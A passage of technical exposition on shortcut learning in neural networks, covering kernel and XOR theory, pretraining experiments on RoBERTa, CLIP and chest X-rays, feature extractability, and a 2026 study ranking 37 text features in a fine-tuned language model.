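Real examples vary widely around their class means, and a few usually fall in the conflict cells. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses this situation for a linear network, using the neural tangent kernel. The data form clusters, where cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, with a bell-shaped spread around its mean μ_k. Lim, Kim and Moon assume that the clusters that fit the shortcut contain far more examples than those that conflict with it. They set no exact threshold, but in most of their experiments about 95% of the examples fit the shortcut.

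They prove that each eigenfunction scores an input by its dot product with one fixed direction, and that the eigenvalue is

λ_i = σ² + a_i

Here σ² is the average variance within the clusters. The number a_i is an eigenvalue of the matrix Σ π_k μ_k μ_kᵀ. It measures how far the cluster means lie from the origin along direction i, with each cluster weighted by its share of the examples. If the means are of similar length, directions that point towards large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. These are the shortcut's directions, because most examples fit the shortcut.

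Suppose u and v have lengths 3 and 2, as in the class-mean calculation. If all four cells held equally many examples and u and v were perpendicular, the top two eigenfunctions would be language, with a = 9, and kind of text, with a = 4. If the conflict cells are empty, only the direction u + v has a value of a above zero. The two features then merge into one eigenfunction, so an eigenfunction is not always a feature that a person would name. If the variance is also equal in every direction, the trained classifier labels the conflict cells as the class-mean classifier does.

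A second result describes the network after training. If the cluster means are perpendicular to one another and the loss is squared error, the network's weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

π_k|μ_k| / (σ² + π_k|μ_k|²)

If one cluster has 47.5% of the examples and another has 2.5%, and both means have length 1, the weights are about 0.49 and 0.05 when σ² is 0.5. They are about 0.98 and 0.71 when σ² is 0.01, and equal when there is no variance. An imbalance between clusters thus affects the final classifier only because examples vary within each cluster. Lim and colleagues therefore criticise the earlier kernel analysis for assuming tight clusters, because that assumption removes this effect. They also acknowledge that a longer mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so the direction that the network learns first may not have the largest weight in the end.

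These results bear on a rival explanation, that the loss function causes shortcut learning. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, tends to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. One proposed remedy is to penalise large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that, as this penalty grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would produce. Squared error also leads to shortcuts, so maximising the margin cannot be the only cause.

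Their evidence for larger networks is less firm. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and measured how closely the true labels and a set of "shortcut labels", which count only waterbirds on water as waterbirds, aligned with the top eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. The shortcut labels aligned better on average. With ordinary cross-entropy, the difference was 0.015, smaller than the spread of 0.045 across five runs. The difference was 0.018 with both squared error and cross-entropy plus the penalty for large outputs, clearly larger than the spreads of 0.008 and 0.006. The researchers had also chosen the shortcut labels after looking at the network's predictions, so the comparison does not show that they could have identified the shortcut from the kernel in advance.

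### Simplicity bias and the XOR theorem

A feature can also be more available because the rule that connects it to the label is simpler. Networks tend to learn simple rules rather than complicated ones that predict the label as well or better, which is called simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks relied on a feature linearly related to the label, even though a nonlinearly related feature was more predictive.

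LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result of this kind. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Every input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The intended label is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same:

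y = −x₁x₂

Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. The shortcut is the third number, x₃, which equals the label in all but a fraction ε of the examples. The remaining numbers are random noise. The XOR of x₁ and x₂ is always right, so it predicts the label better than x₃ whenever ε is above zero.

The network has two layers with ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers from small random weights, with new examples at every step. The theorem requires the learning rate, the batch size, the width of the network and the size of the initial weights to lie within certain ranges. Its condition on the correlation is

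ε ≪ 1 / log d

which means that ε × log d shrinks to zero as d grows. After roughly log(d)/η steps, with a probability of at least 1 − d^(−C) for some large constant C, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on examples that fit the shortcut and at most d^(−C) on those that conflict with it. For long inputs, that is almost 100% on the matched cells and almost 0% on the conflict cells. In the absence of the shortcut, a comparable amount of training is enough to learn XOR.

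The proof tracks how the weights change during training. From the first step, each unit's weight on x₃ receives a consistent push, because x₃ alone predicts the label. The push towards XOR depends on how the unit's random initial weights happen to combine x₁ and x₂. It starts out weaker by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic terms. Both parts can grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start.

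Soon the network classifies the matched examples confidently by x₃. Confident correct answers produce very small gradients, so most of the training data stops helping the network learn XOR. Researchers call this kind of effect gradient starvation. The conflict examples still produce large gradients, but the condition on ε ensures that they are too rare to stop the shortcut's weight from growing. The proof needs the condition only for this later stage.

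A fixed share of conflict examples, even 1%, violates the condition once d is large enough. For this case LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a calculation for a single idealised unit. In that calculation, the weight on x₃ stops growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut equals 1 − ε, the shortcut's actual reliability. The XOR part then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2ε(1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/ε)

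until it overtakes the shortcut. If it starts at a size of 0.01, overtaking takes nearly five times as long with ε = 0.01 as with ε = 0.1, and about 32 times as long with ε = 0.001. As ε approaches zero, so does the rate, which fits the company's dataset, where no conflict examples exist to correct the shortcut.

In simulations with d = 100, some units eventually learned XOR when ε was large enough, while others kept the shortcut. So whether a network appears biased towards the shortcut on such data may depend on when training stops.

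### What these models leave out

The network the company would fine-tune is far more complicated than any of these models. The class-mean calculation and the eigenfunction theorems describe linear classifiers, and the analysis by Hermann and colleagues describes an extremely wide two-layer network with a fixed kernel. A fixed kernel excludes feature learning, in which training changes how the network represents its inputs. The XOR theorem allows feature learning, but it covers only two-layer networks with inputs of +1s and −1s and a single shortcut.

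Most of the theory also describes training from scratch. In the XOR model, the shortcut has an early advantage because the initial weights are small and random, whereas a pretrained network may already represent the intended concept. A different initialisation could reverse this advantage, and Lim and colleagues found opposite preferences in a pretrained and an untrained network.

The class-mean calculation can start from a pretrained network's activations, but it takes the lengths of u and v as given. It cannot predict whether language or code will have the longer vector in a particular language model, so researchers have to measure the activations.

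## Experiments that vary the pretraining

Researchers test how pretraining affects which feature a network favours by fine-tuning networks with different pretraining on the same biased data, then comparing how they handle examples that conflict with the shortcut. Language networks pretrained on much more text relied more on grammar and less on superficial features. In image recognition, pretraining usually did little to offset a biased fine-tuning set. The experiments also differed in how many conflict examples the training set contained, how far fine-tuning moved the weights, and what the networks had learned beforehand.

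### RoBERTa with 1 million to 30 billion words

The experiments with the Mixed Signals Generalization Set date from 2020 and use networks that are small by current standards, but they cover a very wide range of pretraining text sizes. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa networks on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, with three networks each for 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth network was the public RoBERTa, pretrained on roughly 30 billion words.

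The four linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "ing", and the control construction. "Sue is eager to sleep" contains the control construction because Sue is the one who is eager. "Sue is likely to sleep" does not, because nobody is "likely" in the same sense. The five surface features are whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", is longer than a set length, and is capitalised like a title.

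A network cannot detect the linguistic features just by spotting a keyword. In the main-verb task, for instance, sentences in both classes contain a verb ending in "ing". This is the main verb in one class and part of a subordinate clause in the other, so the network has to work out the structure of the sentence.

Each network went through 9 control tasks, one for each feature, and 20 confounded tasks, one for each pair, with four different shares of counterexamples. Warstadt and colleagues repeated everything with three learning rates, which makes

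13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

Most networks did almost perfectly on the control tasks, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words were poor at recognising adjectives and the control construction. Even a network pretrained on only 1 million words could learn to recognise an irregular verb or find the main verb when no other feature predicted the labels. When the training set was completely confounded, however, all the networks pretrained on up to 1 billion words followed the surface features overall. Only the public RoBERTa favoured the linguistic features with any regularity, and it still followed the surface features much of the time.

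Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100 sentences) with counterexamples from the conflict cells, labelled according to the linguistic feature. At each level of pretraining, they looked for the point at which models began to use linguistic rules more than surface rules.

| Words of pretraining | Preference without counterexamples | Share of counterexamples at which linguistic rules begin to overtake |
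|---|---|---|
| 1 million | surface | changeover incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | mixed, often linguistic | already under way at 0% |

In the fully confounded test, which has no counterexamples, networks pretrained on 10 million words and on 1 billion words both preferred surface features. When counterexamples were added, the networks pretrained on 1 billion words needed fewer of them to switch to linguistic features. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that networks learn to extract linguistic features early in pretraining but need far more text to learn to prefer them.

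The results behind these averages varied widely between pairs of features. Most networks ignored sentence length and followed the linguistic feature even without counterexamples. They strongly preferred capitalisation, and had a weaker preference for particular words and word order. When the surface feature was the word "the", the public RoBERTa was the only network that usually followed the grammar without counterexamples. When the task paired irregular verbs with capitalisation, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples to generalise reliably by the verb, and the networks pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The networks pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped relying on capitalisation in this task but never adopted the verb rule, so evidence against a shortcut does not guarantee that a network will find the intended concept.

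The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is the most important in the table and the hardest to interpret. The public RoBERTa's text was more varied as well as larger, because it included news, web pages and stories in addition to Wikipedia and books. It was also a single network from another team's training run, and later work on pretraining seeds, described among the safeguards for the conflict test, found that networks with almost the same pretraining loss can generalise differently after fine-tuning. The trend among the 12 smaller networks is better controlled, because their text came from the same two sources in roughly constant proportions. However, the networks trained on 1 million words had only 45 million weights, compared with 125 million for the others.

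The result also has limits. Warstadt and colleagues note that networks like the public RoBERTa still use shortcuts in natural language inference, where the intended concept combines grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world. They suggest that learning and preferring such complicated features takes more pretraining than learning a rule about irregular verbs.

### What the starting weights can decide

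Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from work on images. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, they argue that pretraining helps a network extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. They call a change in the data in-support if every new input could reasonably have come from the training source, and out-of-support if some could not. If the training set includes a few waterbirds on land, a test set with many more waterbirds on land is an in-support change. For a network trained only on daytime photographs, a change to night-time ones is out-of-support.

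Their theoretical argument concerns a linear classifier with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. It makes two assumptions. The training inputs lie in a subspace W of the space of possible inputs, meaning that in some directions they do not vary at all. The loss also has a minimum that finite weights can reach. If training starts from the weights w_init, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then ends at

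ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

The proof uses two facts. First, each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input, so every training step stays within W and leaves the part of the starting weights perpendicular to W unchanged. Second, within W, the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, which gradient descent reaches from any start. Pretraining can therefore change the final answer only for inputs with a component outside W.

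For the company's classifier, we can write each passage's activations as two numbers, the first for language and the second for the kind of text, with the same lengths of 3 and 2 as before. Spanish code is (3, 2) and English prose is (−3, −2). If passages do not vary within a cell, all the training data lie on the line through these two points. Both conflict cells, Spanish prose at (3, −2) and English code at (−3, 2), lie off that line.

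Suppose pretraining has produced starting weights of (0, 13), which respond only to the kind of text. These weights can be split into a part along the training line and a part perpendicular to it:

(0, 13) = 2 × (3, 2) + (−6, 9)

Fine-tuning can change only the multiplier of (3, 2), which starts at 2. Call it c. The scores are then

Spanish code: 13c

Spanish prose: 5c − 36

A positive score means "code", so the classifier labels Spanish prose correctly when c is below 7.2 and incorrectly when c is above it. English code always gets the opposite score to Spanish prose, so its label switches at the same value of c. If c rises to 10, Spanish prose scores 14, and the classifier, which previously detected code, sorts both conflict cells by language, although no training passage has contradicted the code rule.

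Whether c gets that far depends on the data and on when training stops. If the classes overlap slightly, c settles at a fixed value. In the company's dataset they do not overlap, so the theorem's second assumption fails. A larger c always reduces the loss there, so c keeps growing, and with enough training the classifier will sort inputs by language. But c grows more and more slowly, because confident correct answers produce small gradients, and a short fine-tuning run may end long before the classifier starts to do so.

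Real activations also vary within each cell, often in every direction. If the training inputs span the whole space, training can change any part of the starting weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the theorem for intuition and test it experimentally in larger networks.

### Pretrained image networks on biased data

A pretrained network usually has higher accuracy than one trained from scratch on both ordinary and changed data, so a simple comparison on the changed data would overstate its robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness, which allows for this. They first plot the accuracy of many networks trained from scratch on ordinary test data against their accuracy on the changed data. After a suitable rescaling of both accuracies, the points lie close to a straight line. The measure is then

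effective robustness = accuracy on the changed data − accuracy that the line predicts

A value of zero means that the network does only as well as its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

For the main experiment they altered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in four ways. Two of the changes were in-support:

- In the tint test, half of the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the other half a random tint. All the test images had random tints, so the tint no longer predicted the class.
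- In the frequency test, half of the classes were rare in training and common in testing, and the other classes the reverse.

The other two were out-of-support. In one, only the test images had a tint, and in the other, the test images were upside down.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks of the same design, including CLIP, which was pretrained on images and their captions. The networks had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tints and the upside-down images, but close to zero for both in-support changes. Neither training the last layer before the rest of the network nor starting CLIP from a classifier built from the class names helped with the biased data.

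There were two exceptions. When the researchers raised the share of class-specific tints from 50% to 90%, the pretrained networks became more robust than the line predicted. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped the networks generalise from the 10% of training images that still had a random tint. The other exception arose when fine-tuning changed the network very little, because of a low learning rate or few passes through the data. CLIP then kept much of its original robustness to the misleading tint but was less accurate on both ordinary and changed images. The researchers set these runs aside because an engineer choosing settings by accuracy on ordinary images would reject them.

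Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used existing variants of ImageNet to compare 55 pretrained networks with 78 trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, no pretrained network had an effective robustness above 1.80%, although the largest had a billion weights and had trained on 2 billion images with captions. On sketches of the same objects, some pretrained networks were far more robust than the line predicted. To test the theory more closely, the researchers trained another classifier to pick out sketches that could pass for ordinary ImageNet pictures. Pretraining helped much less with these, as they had expected, but the classifier picked out only 162 of more than 50,000 sketches. The experiment with artificial tints is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled exactly what changed.

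If extrapolation and bias are separate problems, a remedy for one should have little effect on the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on a network that had to classify satellite images from later years and do well in every region of the world. They combined pretraining with a method that retrains the last layer on data in which all regions have equal weight. The two remedies corrected largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the images that either had corrected alone.

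### CelebA and 64 de-biased examples

Pretraining may be more useful when the fine-tuning data no longer contain the bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by training networks to recognise blond hair. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The ImageNet-pretrained network of Lim and colleagues correctly labelled about 83% of blond women but only 40% of blond men.

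The researchers built a small dataset without this correlation. They took 32 photographs, all of women, and used an image-editing network to change blond hair to brown or black, and other hair to blond. They kept the original pixels outside the hair because the editing network also tended to change eye colour and skin tone. Each original and its edited copy had opposite labels but the same face, age and hairstyle, so the 64 pictures gave a network little besides hair colour to learn from.

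CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA had a worst-group accuracy close to that of networks trained from scratch with the same overall accuracy. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned it on 64 edited pictures, its overall accuracy was high and its worst-group accuracy was well above this trend, averaged over 64 random selections of pictures. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pictures also depended less on gender, but their overall accuracy remained much lower even with many more examples.

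Training on women and testing on men has the same design as the "zero shot" baseline for the company's classifier. The network cannot learn to use gender from the labels, but it still has to recognise blond hair on men. The pretrained network did this better than networks trained from scratch that were equally accurate on women. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect pretraining to improve this kind of extrapolation.

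Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also produced an accurate and robust classifier, though the edited pairs worked better. In both cases the network started as a classifier that CLIP had derived from the words "blond" and "non-blond". With 64 pictures in each batch and 16 passes through the data, fine-tuning took only 16 weight updates, compared with thousands on the full dataset. Part of the robustness may therefore have been present at the start and survived because there were so few updates. A comparison with 64 randomly chosen CelebA photographs would help to separate this effect from the benefit of removing the bias.

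### Chest X-rays and the choice of pretraining data

The amount of fine-tuning also mattered in an earlier medical study. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to diagnose heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected the training patients so that heart failure coincided perfectly with another attribute. In one version, every patient with heart failure was at least 63 years old and every patient without it was younger. Age and heart failure were unrelated in the test set of 111 patients.

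They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared four procedures, all of which started from a network pretrained on ImageNet:

| Further pretraining | Layers fine-tuned on the confounded data |
|---|---|
| None | all |
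| Two large public collections of chest X-rays | all |
| The same two collections | last layer only |
| The same two collections, then pneumonia diagnosis in the hospital's own patients | last layer only |

When age was the confounded attribute, the first procedure gave an AUROC of 0.66 and the last gave 0.84. The last procedure also did best when the attribute was sex or body mass index. To measure the shortcut directly, Jabbour and colleagues calculated how well the heart-failure scores predicted the attribute. Scores from the last procedure predicted it less well than scores from the networks with all layers fine-tuned. Training more of the later layers generally made the diagnosis worse.

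Pneumonia was a useful intermediate task because it shares some visible signs with heart failure, such as fluid in the lungs, and because the researchers chose patients in whom it was unrelated to the confounded attribute. In the public X-ray collections, by contrast, almost all of the 14 diagnostic labels were correlated with age, though often weakly. When age was the confounded attribute, the network pretrained only on these collections relied on age more than the one that had also learned pneumonia, even though both had only their last layer fine-tuned. But the pneumonia stage also trained the network on sicker patients from the relevant hospital, so this comparison alone does not show that the labels' correlation with age caused the difference.

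A second experiment better isolates the effect of the pretraining data by using an artificial shortcut. Jabbour and colleagues blurred each X-ray with one of two filters, which let them change the correlation between filter and diagnosis without changing the patients. In the fine-tuning data, the filter matched the heart-failure diagnosis perfectly. In the pneumonia stage, they varied the correlation from −1 to 1. The pneumonia stage helped when this correlation was weak and the filters were easy or moderately easy to tell apart. As the correlation approached either extreme, performance fell almost to the level of the network with all its layers fine-tuned.

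A strong negative correlation also did harm, even though it taught the network to connect the filter with the opposite diagnosis. This makes sense if pretraining mainly affects which features the last layer can use. Once the filter is prominent in the activations, the last layer can reverse its sign and use it as the shortcut for heart failure.

The study's test set was small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two age results, 0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92, overlap slightly, although the last procedure did better in a paired comparison of the networks. An AUROC over the whole test set also mixes matched and conflict cells. Every network started from ImageNet weights, so the results compare different kinds of pretraining and fine-tuning rather than pretraining with no pretraining.

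### Preferences carried over from pretraining

Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to tell dogs from cats in photographs. In the training set, 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark, so the network could use colour as a shortcut.

In a balanced test set the network gave these results, averaged over five runs:

| Photograph | Labelled "dog" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
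| Pale dog | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Dark dog | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Pale cat | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Dark cat | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy on the two conflict cells, dark dogs and pale cats, averages about 58%. The separate scores show that it ignored colour in dogs and relied on it heavily in cats, rather than using a nearly even mixture of animal and colour throughout. It mostly answered "cat" only when the animal was both a cat and dark. ImageNet has categories for many breeds of dog, which may have helped the network recognise dogs whatever their colour. These scores alone do not show how much of the pattern came from pretraining, but starting from ImageNet was not enough to produce a reliable classifier of dogs and cats.

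Pretraining can introduce a preference that the fine-tuning data would not have produced. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as cats and ships. Tennis balls are a category in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to a tennis ball in the picture, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. The effect of broader pretraining on a shortcut therefore depends on which distinctions it teaches as well as how much data it includes.

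### Why the results differ

The language and image experiments differ most clearly in the number of conflict examples used in fine-tuning. Warstadt and colleagues used none in their main test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a change out-of-support if it introduces a group absent from training. The conflict cells of a completely confounded task meet this definition, so they are a case where Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect pretraining to help. Their rule that pretraining does not correct dataset bias applies when the conflict cells contain enough examples for a network to learn from without pretraining.

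Between these two cases, pretraining may help a network learn more from a few counterexamples. The more text RoBERTa was pretrained on, the fewer counterexamples it needed, and pretraining made image networks somewhat more robust when only 10% of the tints were random. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that pretraining helps language models avoid shortcuts because it makes them generalise better from rare counterexamples.

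CelebA fits this account less well. Blond men are rare in it, yet pretraining gave little effective robustness on the full dataset. This may be because the dataset is large enough to include more than a thousand blond men, whereas the RoBERTa networks had at most 100 counterexamples. A network trained from scratch can learn something from a thousand photographs, which leaves pretraining less of an advantage. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment described here varied the proportion of counterexamples separately from their number.

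The results could also disagree partly because fine-tuning moved the weights by different amounts. CLIP stayed robust to misleading tints under light fine-tuning, but lost that robustness under the settings that gave the best ordinary accuracy. The X-ray networks relied less on shortcuts when fine-tuning changed only the last layer. But freezing the earlier layers cannot help if the shortcut already dominates their activations, because a linear classifier on fixed activations sorts the conflict cells by whichever feature has the longer vector, as the class-mean calculation showed. In the X-ray experiments, freezing worked best after pretraining on a related task that was free of the shortcut.

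The experiments also use different measures. Suppose pretraining raises a network's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 90% and its accuracy on the changed data from 40% to 55%. If networks trained from scratch with 90% ordinary accuracy also score 55% on the changed data, the pretrained network's effective robustness is zero. The linguistic bias score of Warstadt and colleagues measures only which feature the network follows, with no adjustment for ordinary accuracy. Pretraining could therefore reduce errors on conflict examples without producing any effective robustness.

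The company's dataset is completely confounded, and the choice of pretrained model matters most in that situation. The RoBERTa results suggest that adding even a few dozen passages of English code and Spanish prose may change the outcome, and that a more heavily pretrained model will probably need fewer. However, those results come from short artificial sentences, and the number of examples needed varied considerably between pairs of features.

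## Experiments that vary the pair of features

Most of the RoBERTa networks that ignored sentence length relied much more on capitalisation than on grammar, so the result depends on the pair of features as well as the pretraining. Some researchers have tried to predict the result for a given pair by measuring how easily a network learns each feature on its own. A larger 2026 study ran conflict tests on hundreds of pairs and looked for a ranking of features that would explain the results.

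### Description length as a measure of extractability

Lovering and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how extractable each feature is after pretraining and how much evidence the training data contain against the shortcut. Accuracy is a poor measure of extractability because a network may learn two features perfectly but need ten examples for one and thousands for the other. Lovering and colleagues therefore used minimum description length (MDL), a measure from information theory.

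Imagine that a sender and a receiver have the same passages, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. At first the receiver knows nothing, so each two-way label costs one bit. After each block of labels, both sides train the same classifier on everything sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gives probability p then costs −log₂ p bits, which is almost nothing for a confident correct prediction and a lot for a confident mistake. The total is

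MDL = n₁ + Σ (−log₂ pᵢ)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum runs over all later labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels. For an easy feature, the classifier might guess blindly on the first 10 and then give every correct label a probability of 0.99. The description length is then 10 + 990 × 0.0145, or about 24 bits. If the classifier takes 500 labels to reach the same confidence on a harder feature, the description length is about 507 bits. A classifier trained on all 1,000 labels would be equally accurate on both features, but their description lengths differ by a factor of about 21. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) explains that description length with small blocks also measures how quickly a learner finds a regularity.

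Lovering and colleagues let training change the whole network when they computed these lengths. Their measure thus records how fast the network learns a feature through fine-tuning, which is different from how well a probe can read it from fixed activations. They compare the two features with the ratio

relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended concept)

A ratio above 1 means that the intended concept is the easier of the two.

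### How much evidence a model needs

Lovering and colleagues added counterexamples from only one conflict cell, as in a missing-cell test. These examples had the shortcut without the intended concept, because they thought that real datasets often contain such examples but rarely the reverse. For the company's classifier, this would mean adding Spanish prose but no English code, and the evidence against the language rule would be the share of Spanish prose in the training set.

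The first test of the idea used a small recurrent network without pretraining, which had to classify lists of ten numbers. The shortcut was always whether the list contained a 2. When the intended concept was whether the list contained a 1, which is about equally easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training lists were counterexamples. When the intended concept was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples. That feature had a description length of about 398,000 bits, compared with 370 bits for the shortcut. It exceeded the 200,000 bits needed to send the labels without a classifier because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made mistakes on later blocks that took many bits to correct.

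The main experiment trained models to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one task, the intended concept was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was sentence length. Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of features and fine-tuned five models on each, with the share of counterexamples ranging from 0% to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share at which the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, exceeded 0.99.

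The models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended concept was more extractable relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. It was −0.58 for a recurrent network in which only the word vectors were pretrained. Relative extractability usually predicted the required share better than the extractability of either feature alone. When the intended concept was easier to extract than the shortcut, the models often used it without any counterexamples.

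These results concern a narrower kind of generalisation than the conflict test does. Sentences with the intended concept but without the shortcut were hard to write, so the English experiment tested models on new sentences from the same three cells used in training. The number-list experiment tested networks on the fourth cell, and some failed there even though they had learned to recognise the intended concept when the shortcut was also present.

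Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest changing a feature's extractability through an intermediate training task before fine-tuning. The chest X-ray experiment with blurring filters came close to doing this, since an intermediate task that made the filter informative also made the shortcut more harmful. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tests the same account for reinforcement learning.

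### Colour, shape and faces

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on other combinations of these features. Three kinds of network all relied on colour far more than on any other feature. When the researchers left colour out of the comparison, the networks relied most on size, and the order of the other features stayed the same. With photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, although none of the three fully explained their answers.

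To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues estimated each feature's complexity by finding the smallest network that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking closely matches the networks' preferences, but it covers only four features. The networks also started from random weights, so the order reflects how hard the features are to learn from pixels. A pretrained language model has already learned to represent many features of text, so its ranking could be quite different.

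### A tournament of 37 text features

The 2026 study kept one pretrained language model fixed, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights. It covered 37 features with two values each:

| Kind of feature | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4 | contains code, contains many figures |
| Style and voice | 11 | Spanish or English, confident or hedged, emotional or neutral |
| Structure | 6 | tells a story or explains, argues for a position or describes |
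| Content and behaviour | 7 | lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), refusal |
| Inserted marks | 9 | a planted word, a random string, all capitals, leetspeak |

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits, such as 3 for e. The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the study could build all four cells for 663 of them. It ran the conflict test on each of those 663 pairs in both pairings, for a total of 1,326 contests.

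Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, each with specified values for both features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each feature separately. Short programs inserted most of the marks. Both classes used the same topics, and the test passages in the conflict cells had similar lengths.

The study compared full fine-tuning with linear probes. The fine-tuned model read a passage and answered X or Y. Some probes used the model's activations averaged over the whole passage, and others used the activations at the last position of the prompt. In one of the contests, the real case of Spanish code and English prose, the fine-tuned model answered according to language.

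An automated research system did much of the work, although a person designed the experiments and wrote up the results. The author checked the experimental designs and confirmed that the released code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The author is most concerned about the generated passages, which were only spot-checked. The broad pattern across hundreds of pairs therefore deserves more confidence than the secondary experiments, several of which used an earlier set of 21 features.

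### Fitting strengths like chess ratings

The study scored each contest by the log-odds difference D, averaged over the two conflict cells. D is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, so a margin of 5 nats corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the label associated with the winning feature.

Chess ratings give each player one number and predict a result from the difference between two players' numbers. The study did the same for features. If s_i is the strength of feature i, the predicted margin over feature j is

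D_ij ≈ s_i − s_j

and the fitted strengths are those that minimise the sum of (D_ij − (s_i − s_j))² over all pairs. Only differences between strengths matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged.

Suppose language beats code by 6 nats, code beats lying by 4, and language beats lying by 13. No three strengths reproduce these margins exactly, because the first two imply that language beats lying by 10. The best fit gives language a strength of 6.33, code −0.67 and lying −5.67. The predicted margins are then 7, 5 and 12, each off by 1 nat.

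To test the method, the study left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result:

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in margins that the strengths predict (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pairs with the correct winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Simpler explanations did much worse. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance. Word counts predicted it about 67% of the time. The author attributes this to real differences in vocabulary between features such as Spanish and English.

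The test shows that one number per feature summarises the results well, but predicting the result for a left-out pair is easier than predicting the strength of a new feature, because each feature in the pair still appeared in about 35 other pairs. To predict whether a language model will favour an untested feature, researchers need a measure that does not rely on the contests, such as extractability or the size of the feature's effect on the activations.

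For probes on averaged activations, the strength of a feature closely tracked how far it shifted the average, as the class-mean calculation predicts. The match was much weaker for fine-tuning, where a planted string could have a large influence even though it barely changed the average over a passage. The author suggests that fine-tuning may use attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from particular earlier words, to find such strings.

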